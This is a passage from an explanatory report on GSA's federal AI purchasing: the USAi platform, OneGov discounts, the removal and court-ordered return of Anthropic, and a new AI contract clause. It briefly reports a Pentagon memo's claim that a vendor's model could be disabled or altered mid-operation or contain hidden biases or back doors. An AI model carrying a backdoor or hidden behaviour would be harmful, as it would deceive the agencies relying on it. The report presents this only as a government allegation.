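Glenn Parham, a former technical lead for generative AI at the Defense Department, said USAi was not "super novel". He still welcomed it because it could give employees AI without waiting for chief information officers, who were slow to approve even well-known chatbots, he told GovCIO Media & Research in *USAi Platform Breaks Down Barriers to AI for Federal Workforce*. Agencies still have to sign an agreement to join, so USAi does not bypass their management altogether. The day before the launch, agencies' chief AI officers had not yet received a briefing on USAi, according to a person familiar with the matter.

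Five days after USAi opened, Whitman said GSA did not want to provide such a service for the long term and expected the market to take over, FedScoop's *GSA AI chief* (2025) reported. He acknowledged that agencies would not have full control over the service or a free choice of models, and that a general platform would not suit specialised work. Yet GSA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Justification* lists USAi with Login.gov and FedRAMP among its key technology programmes. Charging for USAi gives GSA a way to keep it running for years, although companies already sell comparable chatbots directly to agencies.

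The main thing missing is evidence that USAi improves anyone's work. GSA has published favourable comments from users, one of whom called their work "leaner and quicker". In May 2026, Whitman said of the return from giving every employee a chatbot, "fundamentally, we don't know," and presented the free trial as a way to find out. Usage records alone are not enough to tell whether USAi helps, because an employee may use a chatbot every day and spend as long correcting its drafts as writing them would have taken. GSA would need to compare the time and quality of similar tasks done with and without USAi.

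Three months earlier, in Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026), Whitman had said GSA owed the public "some transparency" about whether USAi was successful. He planned a public report on the platform's first six months and wanted a steering committee of participating agencies. GSA does not appear to have published the report by early December 2026, three months after it ended free access.

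The only outside review so far seems to be an April 2026 report on how agencies buy AI from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. It draws on interviews with purchasing officials at GSA and three other departments. According to GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* (2026), GAO used USAi as a good example because the team had written clear contract terms on who owns the data and reported testing products for reliability before awarding multiyear contracts. GAO recommended that all four agencies collect and share such lessons. Its findings support the way GSA bought the models but do not cover whether employees work better with them or whether the platform is worth its still unpublished price.

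## How GSA sets the terms on which agencies buy AI

GSA's influence over federal AI comes mainly from purchasing. It decides which AI products go into the catalogue that agencies buy from, negotiates discounts, and in October 2026 made a standard clause mandatory in its new AI contracts. In February 2026 it stopped offering Anthropic's products on the president's orders, which a federal judge later ruled unlawful. TTS contributes security reviews and USAi, but other parts of GSA do most of this work.

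### How an agency buys an AI product

The Multiple Award Schedule is GSA's catalogue of contracts. FAS agrees prices and terms with a company in advance, so an agency can place an order without negotiating a contract from scratch. Sales through the Schedule exceeded $52.5 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to GSA. In August 2025, GSA added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the Schedule. Agencies do not have to buy any of them, and they can also buy AI through contracts outside GSA.

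OneGov is GSA's programme of government-wide discounts, which FAS negotiates directly with technology companies. A OneGov agreement sets the price, but an agency still needs a contract to buy through. Executive agencies could buy discounted Claude through the Schedule, while Congress and the courts had to use their own contracts. The head of FAS, not the director of TTS, speaks for both programmes in GSA's announcements.

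TTS plays a part through FedRAMP, whose 20x security reviews prioritize conversational AI. These reviews are separate from GSA's discounts, and a company can have one without the other. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) announced a 40% discount on several products. One of them, Claude for Government, was already authorized at FedRAMP's "High" level, for the most sensitive unclassified work. Another, Claude Enterprise, was still going through FedRAMP 20x for the "Moderate" level, so agencies could get the discount on it before they had a finished review to rely on.

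### From $1 trials to paying for use

The first OneGov offers for AI were almost free. Two of the three companies have since moved to discounts on usage:

| Company | Offer in August 2025 | Offer in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off usage, until December 31, 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency | 40% off usage |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency, until February 28, 2027 |

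Press accounts differ on whether Anthropic charged $1 per agency or per user. GSA originally announced "Access for $1 Per Agency" for up to a year, so the launch price was per agency. When Anthropic extended the offer in September 2026, both Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, and Robles (2026), in *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month*, gave the price as $1 per user. Will cited GSA's website, so the terms may have changed by then. An agency with 10,000 users would pay $1 at the per-agency price and $10,000 at the per-user price. Both are far below the $1.8 million a year it would owe at the $15 monthly licence fee that OpenAI later waived for governments.

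OpenAI's new deal replaced its $1 offer, which ended on September 30. Agencies pay half the usual price per token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. They pay no platform fee and make no minimum commitment, according to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026). State, local and tribal governments can also use the deal.

Anthropic kept its old offer open until the end of October and announced the 40% discount on October 27. The discount also requires no minimum spending and is open to state and local governments. OpenAI's larger discount does not necessarily make its models cheaper to use, because the companies' list prices differ and their models use different numbers of tokens for the same task.

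Google has kept its flat price. It extended its offer first to November 15 and then to February 28, 2027, as Will (2026) reported in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. GSA's website showed the second extension two days after the offer had expired, so an agency budgeting for Gemini in mid-November had little information to work from.

GSA estimated that OneGov had saved more than $1.6 billion as of August 2026 (Robles, 2026, *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI*) and nearly $1.7 billion as of September. It attributed $1.4 billion of the September figure to AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees, or $400 each. But a discount only saves money that an agency would otherwise have spent, and without the $1 offers, many agencies would probably have bought fewer licences or none.

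Anthropic estimates that its October discount will save the government $1 billion. To save that much at 40% off, government customers would have to spend $1.5 billion on Claude usage that would cost $2.5 billion at list prices. Anthropic does not say what period the estimate covers.

In *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, Wilkinson (2026) noted the worry that agencies came to depend on the cheap trials. An agency whose staff used $2 million worth of ChatGPT a year at list prices would have paid $1 under the old offer and would owe $1 million for the same use under the new one. It could switch to another company or limit use, but by then employees may rely on the tool and developers may have connected other software to it. Growth in use would raise the bill further, and Anthropic says that use of Claude in civilian federal agencies rose about twentyfold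 in a year.

Under usage-based pricing, an agency pays little for a tool that few people want. GSA says the cost "scales with actual use". However, the analyst firm Gartner warned that customers struggle to predict their bills because companies do not explain clearly how they count and charge for tokens. Tracy Woo, an analyst at Forrester, said that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost.

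### The removal and return of Anthropic

The dispute over Anthropic began at the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow it to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company on February 24, 2026, to give way by 5 p.m. on February 27 or he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of national security systems.

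About an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The same day, GSA announced that it was removing Anthropic from USAi and the Multiple Award Schedule. GSA Administrator Edward Forst said that building secure AI demands "alignment, trust, and a willingness to make hard calls". GSA cited the president's order and the AI Action Plan, but did not allege any fault in Claude or breach of Anthropic's contract. The decision came from the president, though TTS staff probably switched off the models on USAi, which TTS runs.

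The government's main explanation is a four-page Pentagon memo dated March 2, three days after the ban. In it, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or back doors. He also objected to Anthropic's restrictions and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In court, the government dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a later version.

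Anthropic sued on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the government from enforcing the ban while the case continued. On April 3, about five weeks after removing Anthropic's products from the Schedule, GSA restored them and withdrew its February announcement. It also restored Anthropic's models to its staff chatbot and to the services it offers other agencies.

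On August 27, Lin gave summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, mostly in Anthropic's favour. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had violated due process by giving the company no notice or chance to respond. She also found Hegseth's designation unlawful. Even if the Pentagon's fears had been sound, she saw no evidence that national security required a ban at agencies with no national security role.

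GSA and other civilian agencies argued that they were "merely engaged in internal IT housekeeping, choosing amongst optional AI models". Judge Lin rejected this argument. GSA and seven other civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products because of the president's directive, most of them within hours. Anthropic lost those agencies as customers and could not seek new business from them, so Lin treated the removals as final orders and held that the law did not authorise them. She ruled for five other agencies on the same claim, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision.

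The district court left agencies free to end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means, so GSA could still stop offering Claude over its price or performance.

Anthropic lost its separation-of-powers claim against every defendant. It had argued that the president exceeded his powers by ordering all agencies to stop using its technology, but Lin found that the company's brief references to purchasing laws and Congress's control of spending were not enough to prove this. The judgment therefore does not settle whether a president could order agencies to avoid a company for a reason other than its speech.

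The government appealed the March injunction on April 2, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. decides a separate case about the Pentagon's restrictions. MeriTalk reported that the court had declined to suspend the restrictions in the meantime. It is unclear whether the government has appealed the August judgment. Despite the dispute, GSA and Anthropic agreed on the 40% discount two months later.

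### The new contract clause for AI

In March 2026, soon after the ban, FAS proposed a contract clause that would have given civilian agencies much of what the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to license their AI "for any lawful Government purpose". It did not allow the AI to refuse requests on the basis of the vendor's own policies, though vendors would not have to retrain their models. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* interprets these terms as overriding vendors' safety policies. GSA has since revised the clause twice. Will's account of the final text, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), does not mention whether it keeps the licence requirement.

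GSA first tried to add the clause through a routine update to the Schedule. Companies had only until March 20 to comment, according to JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). They objected to both the informal process and the clause's contents, so GSA extended the deadline and published a revised version as a proposed regulation on June 17, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). GSA received more than 75 comments.

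Around the end of September, GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation" from its purchasing regulation, which lets the agency apply new terms to a whole category of contracts before it completes a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. They may also add it to existing contracts. GSA still plans a formal rule, with another comment period, but has not announced dates. An earlier version of GSA's memo on the deviation came from its Office of Governmentwide Policy, which is separate from TTS.

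The clause's first draft also covered AI that contractors used themselves while working on a GSA contract. The June version narrowed the scope to large language models that process government data, according to PilieroMazza (2026). The issued clause applies when the government buys AI and generally excludes tools that a contractor uses only internally. It covers document and productivity software with AI features, though OMB's purchasing memorandum may exempt some of it.

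The first draft gave the government ownership of everything its employees entered and everything the AI produced. It barred vendors from using this data to train models or plan their marketing, and required them to delete it when the contract ended. OMB's memorandum already required a similar limit on training. The issued clause adds the term "government usage context" for information that exists because an agency used AI and that reveals how the government works. For example, logs showing that an agency's investigators had begun asking about a particular company could reveal an inquiry, even if the logs contained no government documents. Firms that provide hosting, support or security may see government data only as far as the contract requires.

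**Responsibility for other companies' models.** The first draft made contractors responsible for AI they bought from other companies. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company selling a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to guarantee that its AI supplier met every requirement, even though it had accepted the supplier's standard online terms and could not negotiate them.

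Larger companies made the same complaint about the June version. Palantir, which sells data analysis platforms, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything another company's model does (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group representing firms with a significant share of GSA contract sales, argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that contractors can only be responsible for what they control.

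GSA accepted part of this argument, and subcontractors now have to meet the requirements only if they handle government data. But the main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, so the small company in Baker Botts' example could still face much of the same problem. GSA also changed the terms so that after a termination for cause, a contractor owes at most 25% of the order's value for shutting down its AI, or $100,000 on a $400,000 order.

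The first draft banned all foreign AI, including any component that a non-US entity had made or controlled. That would have excluded much open-source software. Under the June version, publishers of models that anyone can download might have to meet contract requirements even if they never dealt with the government. The chipmaker Nvidia warned that this would shut such models out of federal contracts.

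The issued clause still restricts foreign control, but it exempts fully open models and other open-source components. Developers of fully open models publish the design, code, training data and weights (the numerical values a model learns in training). The restrictions apply to models whose developers publish only the weights, although Nvidia and more than 230 other companies had signed a letter in July urging the government to protect open-weight models.

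A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow the "Unbiased AI principles". The first draft of GSA's clause spelled these out: an AI system had to be truthful and nonpartisan and could not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". The issued clause drops the list and most uses of the term "Unbiased AI principles". It requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity and admit uncertainty. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" but noted that the executive order prevented GSA from abandoning the principles entirely (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

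Contractors must still provide documents about the principles on request. The government may also test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, found the phrase unclear and feared officials could use it to reject a company over content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology saw less room for political pressure than in earlier drafts, but still some. The government's power to suspend a model has become broader. The June version allowed suspension until the vendor fixed a performance problem, while the current version allows it "at any time".

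A GSA spokesperson said the revisions reduced duplicate requirements, clarified what contractors must do and made the clause more workable for commercial companies. The statement did not address Palantir's argument that GSA has no independent authority to make a government-wide rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw "many improvements" but thought some terms could still keep technology companies out of the government market. In August, companies had warned that they might go outside GSA's contracts to sell to agencies. If many do, agencies could be unable to buy some products through the Schedule, and GSA's clause would cover less of what the government buys.
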